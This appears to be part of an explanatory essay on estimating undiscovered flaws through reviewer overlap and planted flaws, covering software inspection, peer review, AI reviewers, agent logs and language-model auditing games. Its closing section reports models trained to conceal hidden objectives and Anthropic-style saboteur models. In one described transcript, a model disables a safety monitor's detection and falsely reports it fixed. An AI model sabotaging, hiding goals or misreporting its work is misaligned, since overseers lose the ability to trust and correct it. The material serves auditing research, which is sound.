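*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that searched for citations by label and by name. The two searches tended to find different citations, because an author who has cited something one way has little reason to cite it the other way as well. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label also turned up by name. Based on this overlap, the search had covered an estimated 27% to 35% of all citations, which was almost certainly too low. False matches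 by name also lowered the estimate.

False alarms and failed matches inflate the estimate in reviews, as they do with planted flaws. If 5 of the 10 flaws that only A reported are false alarms, A found 15 real flaws, the estimated total falls from 30 to 22.5, and the estimated number of misses falls from 5 to 2.5. If the organiser fails to match the two reports of a shared flaw, the overlap falls from 10 to 9 and the estimated number of misses rises from 5 to about 7.

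### The evidence from software inspection

Stephen Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs introduced the method to software inspection in 1992. They studied 13 inspections, most of which found between 20 and 50 defects. The inspectors searched design documents independently before meeting, and the researchers applied the skill model to their lists. Nobody knew how many defects the documents had, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said they did. That is weak support, because inspectors who have missed the hard defects have no reason to doubt an estimate that is too low.

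Scott Vander Wiel and Lawrence Votta then ran simulations with five inspectors and 100 defects. The skill model generally underestimated the total, but it did better than the jackknife, which often overestimated it by a wide margin. In later work on real documents, the jackknife did better than the skill model.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) compared capture-recapture estimates with known numbers of defects in real software documents, and the same group extended the analysis in a later study. The data came from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995, in which software professionals read requirements for a cash machine, a parking garage and two pieces of satellite ground software. The documents were 16 to 27 pages long and had between 15 and 29 known defects. These were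 mistakes that people had made while writing the documents or had found later in development, and the experimenters had put them back. Six to eight people read each version without any prescribed technique.

The researchers then formed every possible team of two or more from the people who had read the same document, and estimated the number of defects from each team's lists. With two inspectors, the median estimate was 36% too low under the simplest model, 45% too low under the skill model, and 52% too low with the jackknife. For the cash machine document, which had 29 defects, an error of 52% would mean an estimate of about 14. With three inspectors, the median estimates were 28%, 34% and 28% too low.

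Briand and colleagues had set 20% as the largest acceptable error. With four or more inspectors, the estimators that allow for some flaws being harder to find than others met this limit, with median errors of 5% to 16%. Chao's estimators were among the most accurate on average but were occasionally far off, and one estimate from a team of three was 15 times the true number. The researchers therefore recommended using at least four inspectors and the jackknife estimator. Also allowing for differences in inspectors' skill improved the estimates little further, perhaps because the NASA inspectors were all experienced.

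The true errors may be somewhat larger than these figures, since the documents could have had defects that nobody had found by the time of the experiment. The documents also had few known defects, whereas ecologists usually test their models on populations of 100 to 400. Ecologists' handbooks recommend at least five trapping occasions and preferably seven or ten, but few organisations would pay for ten independent readings of one document.

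If two-inspector estimates are typically 52% too low, the organiser could correct for the bias by roughly doubling them. Briand and colleagues tried this, deriving the correction for each document from all the others. The median error moved close to zero, but the variance of the errors nearly quadrupled. Estimates that had been about right became far too high, and the worst underestimates were still too low. The researchers concluded that the correction does not work for two or three inspectors. They also mention a 1998 study by James Miller in which some models worked reasonably well with three.

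El-Emam and Laitenberger took a more favourable view of estimates based on two inspectors. They argued that an organisation uses the estimate to decide whether to inspect a document again, and a wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose inspectors find 20 of 30 defects, and the rule is to inspect again if they found less than 57% of the defects, the average for inspections in an earlier literature review. An estimate 20% too low puts the total at 24 and the catch rate at 83%. The true rate of 67% is also above the threshold, so the document should pass either way.

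The simulations covered 48 combinations of inspector ability and defect difficulty, with 30 defects and 1,000 simulated inspections for each. Chapman's estimator was the best choice for two inspectors and usually beat the common practice of never inspecting again. But the proportion of correct decisions about whether to reinspect was often below 70%, and it fell sharply when difficulty varied widely. In one combination, two able inspectors had 10 easy defects and 20 hard ones to find. They found 41% of the defects on average, so nearly every document needed another inspection, but the estimate led to the right decision in only 1.9% of the simulated inspections.

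By 2004 the method had been widely studied but was little used. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most of the work consisted of evaluations, that most of these recommended the jackknife, and that the field lacked experience of applying the estimates. Padberg (2002), in *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, was more critical, calling the estimates "far too unreliable", based partly on Briand and colleagues' results. That judgment seems about right for teams of two but too harsh for teams of four or more.

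A simpler alternative to these estimates is to ask inspectors to guess what share of the defects they found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which such guesses had a median error of zero, but the median can be zero even if many guesses were far too high or too low. Briand and colleagues also warn that relying only on guesses makes the decision less transparent. An inspector who had put in little effort would also have a motive to guess high.

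### AI reviewers and agent logs

Language models make repeated reviews inexpensive, which should suit a method that needs four or more reviewers, but it is difficult to get reviewers that fail in different ways. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, had AI models search the same JavaScript code for security holes five times, with identical instructions. Snyk, which sells a security scanner, used the scanner's findings as its reference list. Of the 158 model findings that were on this list, 134 appeared in all five runs. Only 22 of the 161 findings that were not on the list appeared in all five, and 80 appeared in just one.

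These figures show large differences in catchability, even between runs of a single model. The jackknife formula would add 64 to the 161 unlisted findings, for a total of 225. That total would include false alarms and would cover only what more runs of the same models might report. A flaw that none of the models can recognise has a catchability of zero, so it does not affect the overlap, however many times they run. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* gives a similar caution about its estimates, which cover only what its sampling process has yet to draw.

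Using different models does not guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident errors that a specialised decision model made in grading texts, and checked how three language models graded the same items. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against an expected 121. If AI reviewers of a safety case behaved like this, their lists would overlap heavily and the estimate of missed flaws would be much too low.

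*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) describes two projects from 2026 that apply capture-recapture directly to AI reviewers. Daishiro Hirashima's VSAT estimates how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is, treating each of several audit "lenses" as a separate reviewer. Lenses that direct the model to different kinds of flaw would reduce the overlap and make the estimate of missed flaws too high, while blind spots shared by all the lenses would make it too low. The two errors might cancel out, but the overlap alone cannot show whether they do. In the other project, Parit Kansal used language models as judges to estimate the number of wrong labels in a dataset. The intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a raw count.

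Theodoro's own paper has the advantage that the true number of missed items is known. It estimates how many actions by AI agents, which act by calling software tools, are missing from every record. Each record corresponds to a reviewer, and an action missing from all of them corresponds to a missed flaw. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system and kept a complete ledger that the estimator never saw. The three records were traces from the agents' side, access logs from the receiving side, and the final state of the system, including messages sent out. In the main condition, Theodoro shut down, for 15 to 45 seconds, the relays that carried the traces and access logs. As a result, an average of 6.8% of the actions appeared in none of the records.

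Each run had 316 to 353 actions. The estimate compared the actions in either log with those visible in the final state, and its median error was 3.9 actions. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 for technical faults. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate drops from 97% to 90%.

Theodoro also made the estimate using only the two logs, without the final state. The interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions. Both logs were missing the same stretch of time, so their remaining entries matched closely. Reviewers with shared habits can cause the same error by missing the same flaws, but here the misses could be counted.

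From this experiment and four earlier ones with simulated losses, Theodoro draws six conditions for relying on the count:

1. No trusted counter numbers every action. (If one did, the auditor could simply read it.)
2. The auditor can match records of the same action exactly.
3. At least two logs itemise every route that an action can take, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
4. One source is of a different kind from the others.
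5. The actions that the logs lose together are as visible to that source as the rest.
6. The interval allows for losses that come in blocks.

An auditor has to check these assumptions by examining how the system works, because the estimate doesn't show when they fail. In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The share of intervals containing the true number fell to 19%, but the intervals were barely wider than before.

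For a red team or a document review, the fourth and fifth conditions are the hardest to meet. A source of a different kind might be an automated attacker added to a team of human testers, or an engineer who reruns the data analysis while another reads the argument. That source would also have to be as good at finding the flaws the other reviewers overlook as at finding the rest, which nobody can confirm without knowing what the overlooked flaws are. Theodoro's success comes from a single test system, and a real review lacks the complete ledger that made it possible to check the fifth condition there.

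The estimate also requires the flaws to stay the same between reviews. *What an LLM Can Find* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a review assisted by a language model confirmed 29 vulnerabilities in GlobaLeaks, a whistleblowing platform that had already gone through six independent professional audits in thirteen years. Software changes over thirteen years, and some of the 29 may have been newer than the last audit, so the result doesn't establish that all six teams shared a blind spot. Changes to the code between the six audits would also have undermined an estimate from their overlap.

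*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) appears to be the closest published work to red teaming. It gives an upper bound on the probability that the next test session will produce a new kind of failure, rather than an estimate of how many kinds testers have missed. The bound stays valid whenever the tester chooses to stop. The classical method for estimating this probability, Good-Turing, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 10 kinds of failure have each occurred exactly once in 500 sessions, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 2%.

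This probability is easier to estimate than the number of undiscovered failures because very rare failures hardly affect it. But a probability of 2% could come from one undiscovered failure that occurs in one session out of 50, or from 2,000 that each occur in one out of 100,000. The estimate also applies only to sessions like those in the test. Red teamers search in unusual places and change tactics when something works, so their sessions are not a random sample of how the public will use the model.

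### If every reviewer slackens

Suppose a document has 100 equally hard flaws, and two reviewers each have a 60% chance of finding any of them. On average, each finds 60, and 36 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 60 ÷ 36 = 100, and since the lists contain 84 different flaws, the estimated number missed is 16. Now suppose both reviewers put in less effort and their chance halves to 30%. Each finds 30, 9 appear on both lists, and the estimated total is again 100. The lists now contain only 51 different flaws, so the organiser learns that the pair missed about half. But this estimate is less certain because it depends on a much smaller overlap, and its standard error rises from about 6 flaws to about 20.

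The overlap shows that coverage was low, but not why. The reviewers could just as well have lacked skill or time as effort. Evidence about effort would require a comparison in which the same reviewers had equal time and equally difficult documents, but only some of them expected a later check.

The overlap reveals even the low coverage only if the reviewers read the whole document with less attention. Suppose they instead read the first half properly and skip the rest. If the first half contains half the flaws, each reviewer still finds 30, but they now share 18, so the estimate is 30 × 30 ÷ 18 = 50. Their lists contain 42 different flaws, so the pair appears to have missed 8 when it has missed 58. If one reads only the first half and the other only the second, they share no flaws, and Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 960.

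A reviewer short of time or interest seems more likely to skip an appendix than to read every line half as attentively, and two reviewers may well skip the same one. The organiser could look at where in the document the reviewers found flaws. If neither found any in an appendix, it might have no flaws, or neither reviewer might have read it. Planting a few flaws there would help to distinguish the two.

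## Whether planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones

In the running example, the reviewer caught 15 of 20 planted flaws and found 30 real ones. The estimate of 40 real flaws in total assumes that real flaws are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the reviewer catches real flaws at only half the rate of planted ones, or 37.5%, the total is 80, and the reviewer missed 50 real flaws rather than the estimated 10.

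Write q for the catch rate on real flaws divided by the catch rate on planted ones. The formula becomes

N = r × S ÷ (q × s)

| q | Catch rate on real flaws | Real flaws in total | Real flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 90% | 33 | 3 |
| 1 | 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 56% | 53 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 80 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 19% | 160 | 130 |

The estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. If real flaws are easier to find than planted ones, the estimate is at most 10 too high, because the reviewer cannot have caught more than 100% of the real flaws. If real flaws are harder to find, there is no limit to how far too low the estimate can be. The 95% interval for this example, 31 to 63, accounts only for chance and doesn't include 80.

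Nobody can measure q for flaws that are still undiscovered. Researchers have, however, compared planted flaws with real ones that somebody had already found.

### Planted and real bugs in programs

Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, used 17 programs that different people had written to the same specification. They made simple changes to the code to produce 408 versions with one planted error each, then measured how long each version ran before it failed. Some planted errors caused failures quickly and others very rarely, and the programs' real errors also varied widely.

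Crude changes can therefore produce very obscure errors. But two groups of errors can cover the same range of difficulty and still differ in average difficulty, which the formula depends on. Errors of the same type also differed in difficulty, so planting the right types would not have been enough to make the two groups equally hard to find. Occasionally, a planted error corrected a real one.

Software tools can now plant flaws automatically, for example by replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Engineers call the altered program a mutant. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues compared mutants with 357 real faults from five open-source programs. For 73% of the real faults, the tests that exposed the fault also exposed mutants that the other tests had missed. The other 27% had no such mutants, so a tester could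 do very well on mutants and still miss many of those faults.

The evidence on planted security bugs is less favourable. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) tested eight fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program many varied inputs to make it crash, on 20 targets for a total of more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found planted bugs but none of the 50 known real ones, probably because the two kinds lay in different places relative to the paths through the program that fuzzers usually explore. Since the fuzzers found no real bugs, the seeding formula would have given an estimate of zero real bugs, whatever share of the planted ones they caught.

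DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested AI systems on planted and real flaws together in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of open-source code for security flaws without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and 18 real ones. DARPA had originally announced 70 planted flaws, which would have made the catch rate 77%, so even the organiser's count of planted flaws can be wrong.

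With the corrected counts, the formula gives 18 × 63 ÷ 54 = 21 real flaws, of which the systems missed three. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 25 real finds instead of 18 in *SoK*, an analysis of the competition, which raises the estimate to 29 and the number missed to four. Both estimates seem implausibly low for so much code, and the competition's design suggests that the planted flaws were easier to find than the real ones.

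Some challenges directed the systems to a recent change in the code. The systems had far less to search when that change contained a planted flaw. Those changes were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while changes without a planted flaw, which tested only whether the systems could find real flaws, ranged from about 3,200 lines to over a million.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an ordinary fuzzer on the planted flaws under ideal conditions, and it found 34 of the 63. The organisers had made many of these easy on purpose, to test how well the systems could repair flaws and tell them apart. At least three planted flaws were backdoors labelled with a "flag" string, as in a hacking contest.

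The planted flaws were also mostly in C programs (40 of 63), while the real finds were mostly in Java programs (12 of 18). In one Java program, a planted flaw made the software hang so often that the systems could not explore two other planted flaws behind it. A planted flaw could hide a real one in the same way.

The formula is of little use when few real flaws are found, as in the semifinal. Competitors there found 22 planted flaws and one real flaw, which was in the database program SQLite (DARPA, 2024). With a catch rate of 37% on the planted flaws, that one find gives an estimate of about three real flaws in total.

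### Planted errors in manuscripts

Medical journals planted errors to test human reviewers long before AI could review papers. Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers (*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, 1998). The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, or 25%.

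Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, tested 607 reviewers on three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. The reviewers caught an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had little effect. Reviewers most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

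Neither experiment can show whether reviewers catch real errors at these rates, because both scored reviewers only on errors that the researchers chose to plant. If reviewers did, a submitted paper would contain three or four times as many major errors as a typical reviewer reports.

Recent tests of AI reviewers show that this choice has a large effect. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used the language models GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert errors that would undermine a paper's main claims. They then removed errors that looked too easy to find. In the last filter, a fresh copy of the model that wrote each error searched the paper for it, and the researchers discarded the errors it found. Only 7% of GPT 5's errors and 39% of Gemini's passed all the filters.

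The finished benchmark has 713 errors, each in its own copy of a paper. GPT 5 did best of the five models tested, catching 39% when each model could name ten suspect passages per paper. Filtering lowered that score. The last filter removed more than half of the errors GPT 5 had planted that reached it, mostly because GPT 5 could find them.

The first errors that Litvak (2026) planted in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* were so basic that the AI reviewers' scores immediately hit the ceiling. Litvak then made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting information, such as the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. Of the final 100 errors, the best of 11 systems, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

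An organiser can reasonably adjust a test until it separates good reviewers from bad ones. But doing so largely determines the catch rate, so the organiser can't then use that rate to estimate the number of real flaws.

A low score can also reflect what a reviewer chooses to report. In *ProReviewer* (2026), 115 papers each contained one planted error, and the best system caught 27% of the errors. It had recorded some of the others in its working log but left them out of its review.

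Even a catch rate for one type of error may not carry over from one field to another. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The table shows the catch rates for GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions.

| Type of planted error | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented citation | 18% | 58% |
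| Wrong or inconsistent number | 80% | 91% |
| Mathematical error | 76% | 91% |
| General, such as a contradiction or typo | 73% | 84% |
| All types | 61% | 81% |

The difference is largest for citations. Zubeldia and colleagues found that general knowledge of the field was enough to expose 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models' knowledge of the machine-learning literature also seemed better. The researchers' own system, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers, scored about the same in both fields, 47% in astrophysics and 53% in machine learning.

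Errors with the same label can also differ in how hard they are to find. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. Their best system, which also used GPT-5.5, caught 72% of errors overall and 85% of those in experimental design, but only 47% of small mathematical changes such as a flipped sign. In the table above, GPT-5.5 caught 76% and 91% of errors that were also labeled mathematical.

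Nguyen and colleagues warn that AI-written errors may make AI reviewers look better than they are, because the models that write errors and those that look for them may notice the same mistakes. Some planted errors may also not be errors. When the researchers checked 40 by hand, they judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. A reviewer who correctly ignores a harmless change will be scored as having missed an error.

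### The same reviewers on planted and real errors

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to compare planted flaws with real ones, running the same AI reviewers on both. They planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 AI conference papers, one per copy. To grade severity, they mapped each paper's argument and counted the steps between the altered statement and a main claim. Their own review system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that directly affected a main claim, and a smaller share of those further away.

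The researchers then used papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv with a comment explaining the error. The system found the error described in the comment in 16% of cases and raised at least a similar concern in 26%. Taking 26% for real errors and 70% for planted ones gives a q of about 0.37. In the running example, that would mean about 107 real flaws, 77 of them missed.

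This value of q is only a rough guide, because the two sets differ in other ways. The planted errors were in AI papers, which the review systems were designed for, while the withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics. Some withdrawal comments were also too vague to match with confidence. For example, one cited a flaw in Lemma 9, but the AI judge did not count a review that questioned the proof of Lemma 9 as an exact match. But part of the gap may come from clumsy planting. Human raters read 50 of the contradictions and found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences.

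The planted errors also exaggerated the differences between reviewers. Teo and colleagues' system caught about four times as many of the most severe planted contradictions as the strongest competing system, but it raised a similar concern on withdrawn papers only 1.4 times as often as the next-best system. An organiser who only wants to choose the better reviewer can still be misled about how much better it is.

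Other results point the opposite way. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested AI reviewers on 29 real errors in proofs and equations, from 26 papers whose authors later corrected or retracted them. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 55% in a single pass. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and uses more computing power on the difficult ones, caught 90% with the same model.

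In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 2% of the planted mathematical errors in astrophysics with one-sentence instructions and 45% with detailed ones. Real errors look easier to catch in this comparison, but the tests differ even more than Teo and colleagues' two. An error that forces a retraction is usually more serious than a wrong sign on a minor term, and the instructions alone changed the catch rate by more than 40 percentage points. I would not trust any single value of q from this evidence, and an organiser shouldn't assume it is 1.

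### Flaws that experts documented

Collections of real flaws avoid the problem of imitation, but they contain only flaws that somebody found. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes one such collection, built from withdrawn papers. The researchers started with 6,018 papers that had critical errors and kept 2,190 after a first screening for clear explanations. They then removed, among others, papers whose errors a reader probably couldn't detect from the manuscript alone, such as a bug in the code or unreliable raw data. This is fair to the reviewers, but it leaves errors that are easier to catch than real errors in general.

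Such collections are also incomplete. Jayaram and colleagues took the errors they used from a set described in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025). An author's acknowledgement or a retraction notice confirms each error in that set, but the same papers may contain other errors that nobody recorded.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) combines both approaches in five datasets of worked answers to difficult questions. Three contain planted errors. For one, a language model drafted wrong solutions to science questions, and experts rewrote most of them so that the errors would fool a non-specialist. For another, a model inserted bugs into programs, and the researchers kept only bugs that the same model then failed to detect.

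The other two datasets record mistakes that language models made in their own arguments. In one, called CELS, experts in law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban checked 452 arguments sentence by sentence. Nobody planted the individual mistakes, but the researchers invited some by asking the models to argue for both the right and the wrong answer to each question.

An organiser who plants errors at least knows what was changed, whereas experts may disagree about what counts as a documented error. In the surgical part of CELS, both reviewers objected to 598 sentences, and only one objected to another 479. If all 479 are real flaws, the overlap formula for two reviewers gives an estimate of up to 96 more that both missed, depending on how the 479 divide between the reviewers. That estimate would be too low if some flaws are harder to find than others, and too high if some objections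 were false alarms.

### Making planted flaws more realistic

An organiser can reuse real flaws from past incidents, as the experimenters did when they put old defects back into NASA's requirements documents. But reviewers may recognise these flaws. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge modelled most of their flaws on past vulnerabilities but wrote new versions, because the originals could have been in the AI systems' training data. Teo and colleagues turned off web search for the withdrawn papers so that the reviewer could not look up the authors' comments.

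Old flaws are also ones that somebody found, often because they were easy to find. Those that got past an earlier review and surfaced years later better represent the flaws reviewers miss. However, planting only these would make the estimate of the total number of flaws too high, because the material presumably has easy flaws as well.

The organiser could also match the difficulty of planted and real flaws by giving both to trial reviewers and keeping the planted flaws that they catch about as often as the real ones. This works only if the same flaws are hard for the trial reviewers and for the reviewers in the actual test. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the teams' systems found 22 planted flaws that the ordinary fuzzer could not, and missed some that it could. Planted flaws that were as hard as real ones for the fuzzer might therefore not have been as hard as real ones for the systems.

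Reporting catch rates by type corrects for a planted set with the wrong mix of flaws. Suppose 10 of the 20 planted flaws are design errors, of which the reviewer catches 9, and 10 are calculation errors, of which the reviewer catches 6. If 27 of the 30 real finds are design errors and 3 are calculation errors, the estimated total is 27 ÷ 0.9 + 3 ÷ 0.6 = 35. If 3 are design errors and 27 are calculation errors, the estimated total is 3 ÷ 0.9 + 27 ÷ 0.6, or about 48. The pooled formula gives 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 in both cases.

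Splitting the planted flaws by type leaves a smaller sample for each type. With 6 caught out of 10, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 26% to 88%, so finding 27 real calculation errors could imply a total of 31 to 103. Litvak proposes a similar correction for AI reviewers, in which an error type with a 10% catch rate counts ten times, but notes that it does not work for types that no system can catch.

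The organiser can also compare the estimate with the flaws that surface later. Suppose the estimate was 10 missed flaws, but over the next year users report 25 that were already present during the review. The total is then at least 55, the reviewer caught at most 55% of the real flaws, and q is at most 0.73. The organiser can use 0.73 as an upper limit for the next review of similar material.

Flaws discovered later set only a minimum on how many the review missed, so they can show that an estimate was too low but can't confirm that an estimate is right. They also come too late for the decision the review was meant to inform.

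### Kinds of flaw that nobody has thought of

Litvak chose errors from a list of 62 types, based partly on existing checklists. Xi and colleagues avoided a fixed list by starting from each paper's own claims, but a language model still had to think of a way to undermine each claim. Reusing past incidents adds only kinds of flaw that somebody has already recognised. The same limit applies to unwanted behaviours that researchers deliberately train into a language model.

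Nobody can plant a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of, and reviewers are unlikely to report one. If they report none, such flaws affect none of the three counts in the seeding formula. In the running example, the estimate would be 40 whether the material had no such flaws or a hundred.

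## Searching a language model for a planted behaviour

An organiser can plant a bug in software by editing the code. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody writes by hand, so researchers have to plant an unwanted behaviour by training the model further. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology labs. In an auditing game, one group trains such a model and another group tries to find the behaviour without being told what it is.

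These games test the people and tools that examine real models. Anthropic audits new Claude models before releasing them, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of the company's methods, alongside fixed tests and monitoring.

### How researchers plant and hide a behaviour

Researchers can plant a behaviour by training a model on examples of it. They instruct one model to behave in the unwanted way, collect its conversations, delete the instruction from them, and train a second model on the result. The second model learns to behave that way without the instruction. Researchers can also train a model on descriptions of the behaviour, using thousands of invented articles and reports about a model that has it.

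In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used both methods on copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on 6,000 conversations. Half demonstrated the behaviour, and half were ordinary conversations that kept the model behaving normally on most requests. They trained other copies on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the behaviour had appeared.

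Models trained in these ways often reveal the behaviour when an auditor asks about it. According to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, those trained on documents admitted it in about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations in about 9%. To make the models conceal it, the researchers used an automated attacker to extract admissions, had another model rewrite the answers without them, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. A stricter version, which also used the original admissions as examples of what not to write, lowered the rates to about 2% and 1% respectively.

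Organisers also have to check that training actually planted the behaviour, because auditors can't miss a behaviour the model doesn't have. AuditBench tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour, and all 56 models showed theirs more often than the original Llama did.

The rules of a game set the auditors' time and access. Auditors with only chat access can send messages and read the answers. Auditors with the weights can also examine the model's internal activity or train it further. Access to the training data can help even more, since some of the documents may describe the behaviour outright.

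### One hidden objective and four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They planted in a language model a tendency to exploit errors in reward models. A reward model is a second model that developers use during training to predict how human raters would score answers. It makes mistakes, and the model being trained can learn to exploit them instead of doing what people want.

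Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes, or biases, and taught a version of Claude about them. One reward-model bias favoured recipes with chocolate, whatever the dish. Another favoured variable names in a style that Python programmers don't normally use. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* quotes Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, calling the work a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project".

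*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original researchers trained the model, first on synthetic documents about the biases and then on example answers that exploited them. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, to strengthen the habit and teach the model to hide it. The model had a reason to hide the habit because one of the invented biases gave extremely low scores to any answer that admitted such flaws could affect a model's behaviour.

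The researchers left five biases out of the later training, so those five appeared only in the documents. If the model exploits them too, it has learned something more like a general aim than a list of habits picked up in that training.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had the weights and a sample of the training data all found the objective. The fourth had only an ordinary paying customer's access and failed despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks told VentureBeat that human teams spend "a few days" on such audits.

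It is plausible that auditors need access to the weights or the data, but this result is weaker evidence for that than it is often taken to be, because it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail for another reason, such as less skill or bad luck, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access.

One successful technique exploited a gap in the concealment training. The researchers had trained the model to keep its objective secret when it answered as the assistant, but not when it wrote the user's side of a conversation. When asked to write the user's next message, it sometimes revealed the objective. Marks and colleagues found information about the biases in 1.2% of these samples, and in 11.4% of samples in which the model continued a third-person description of the assistant. At the 1.2% rate, an auditor who draws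 100 samples has about a 70% chance of getting at least one that reveals something, but still has to recognise it.

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that a person can try to interpret. Some components became active when the model was exploiting a bias, even in answers to harmless questions.

The replication planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, using a simpler training method instead of reinforcement learning. The new model also exploited the biases held back from training. But after concealment training, both sampling techniques almost never revealed anything. A sparse autoencoder found a component that was active when the model exploited a bias. Since Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did not run an auditing game, they are unsure whether this component would have led a team to the objective.

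The two models have the same planted flaw, but a technique that works on one fails on the other. How easy the behaviour is to catch therefore depends on how the organisers planted and hid it, as well as on what it is.

### Anthropic's test of its own audit

In January 2026 Anthropic used this method to test its own safety checks. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and ran a light version of its usual pre-release audit on them, as described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. The company uses Claude to write research code, generate training data and assess other models, so a model that sabotaged this work could make the next generation less safe.

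All five models in the test were based on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with added knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. The two benign models were that version itself and a copy trained on documents derived from Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. To train the other three as saboteurs, the researchers took real records of Anthropic staff using Claude and instructed a model to sabotage the tasks in them. They then removed the instruction and the model's private planning before training on the results.

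The instruction for two of the saboteurs called for sabotage that a monitor would not easily notice. One of these two also read invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic over safety violations. The instruction for the third called for as much damage as possible. None of the three learned to hide from an audit, and all of them sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. In one transcript, somebody asks a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that keeps running out of memory. The saboteur makes the monitor's detection functions return empty results and reports that the problem is fixed.

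An automated auditing agent called Petri first generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. Bowman classified them all correctly, giving each saboteur a ">97% chance that they're trying to sabotage us" and each benign model less than 50%.

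Only the most destructive of the three saboteurs stood out in the automated agent's summaries and average scores. The other two scored no worse on average than the benign models and weren't flagged in the summaries, although some of their transcripts contained open sabotage and even statements of intent.

The evidence disappeared when the agent combined the transcripts. Suppose 10 of a model's 2,100 transcripts show blatant sabotage and score 10 on a ten-point scale, while the rest average 3. The overall average is 3.03, so a harmless but clumsy model that averages 3.1 would look worse. Sorting the transcripts by score would put the ten bad ones at the top. Bowman did roughly this by reading transcripts with high scores for worrying behaviour. Scores for "bizarre" behaviour also led to many of the incriminating examples.

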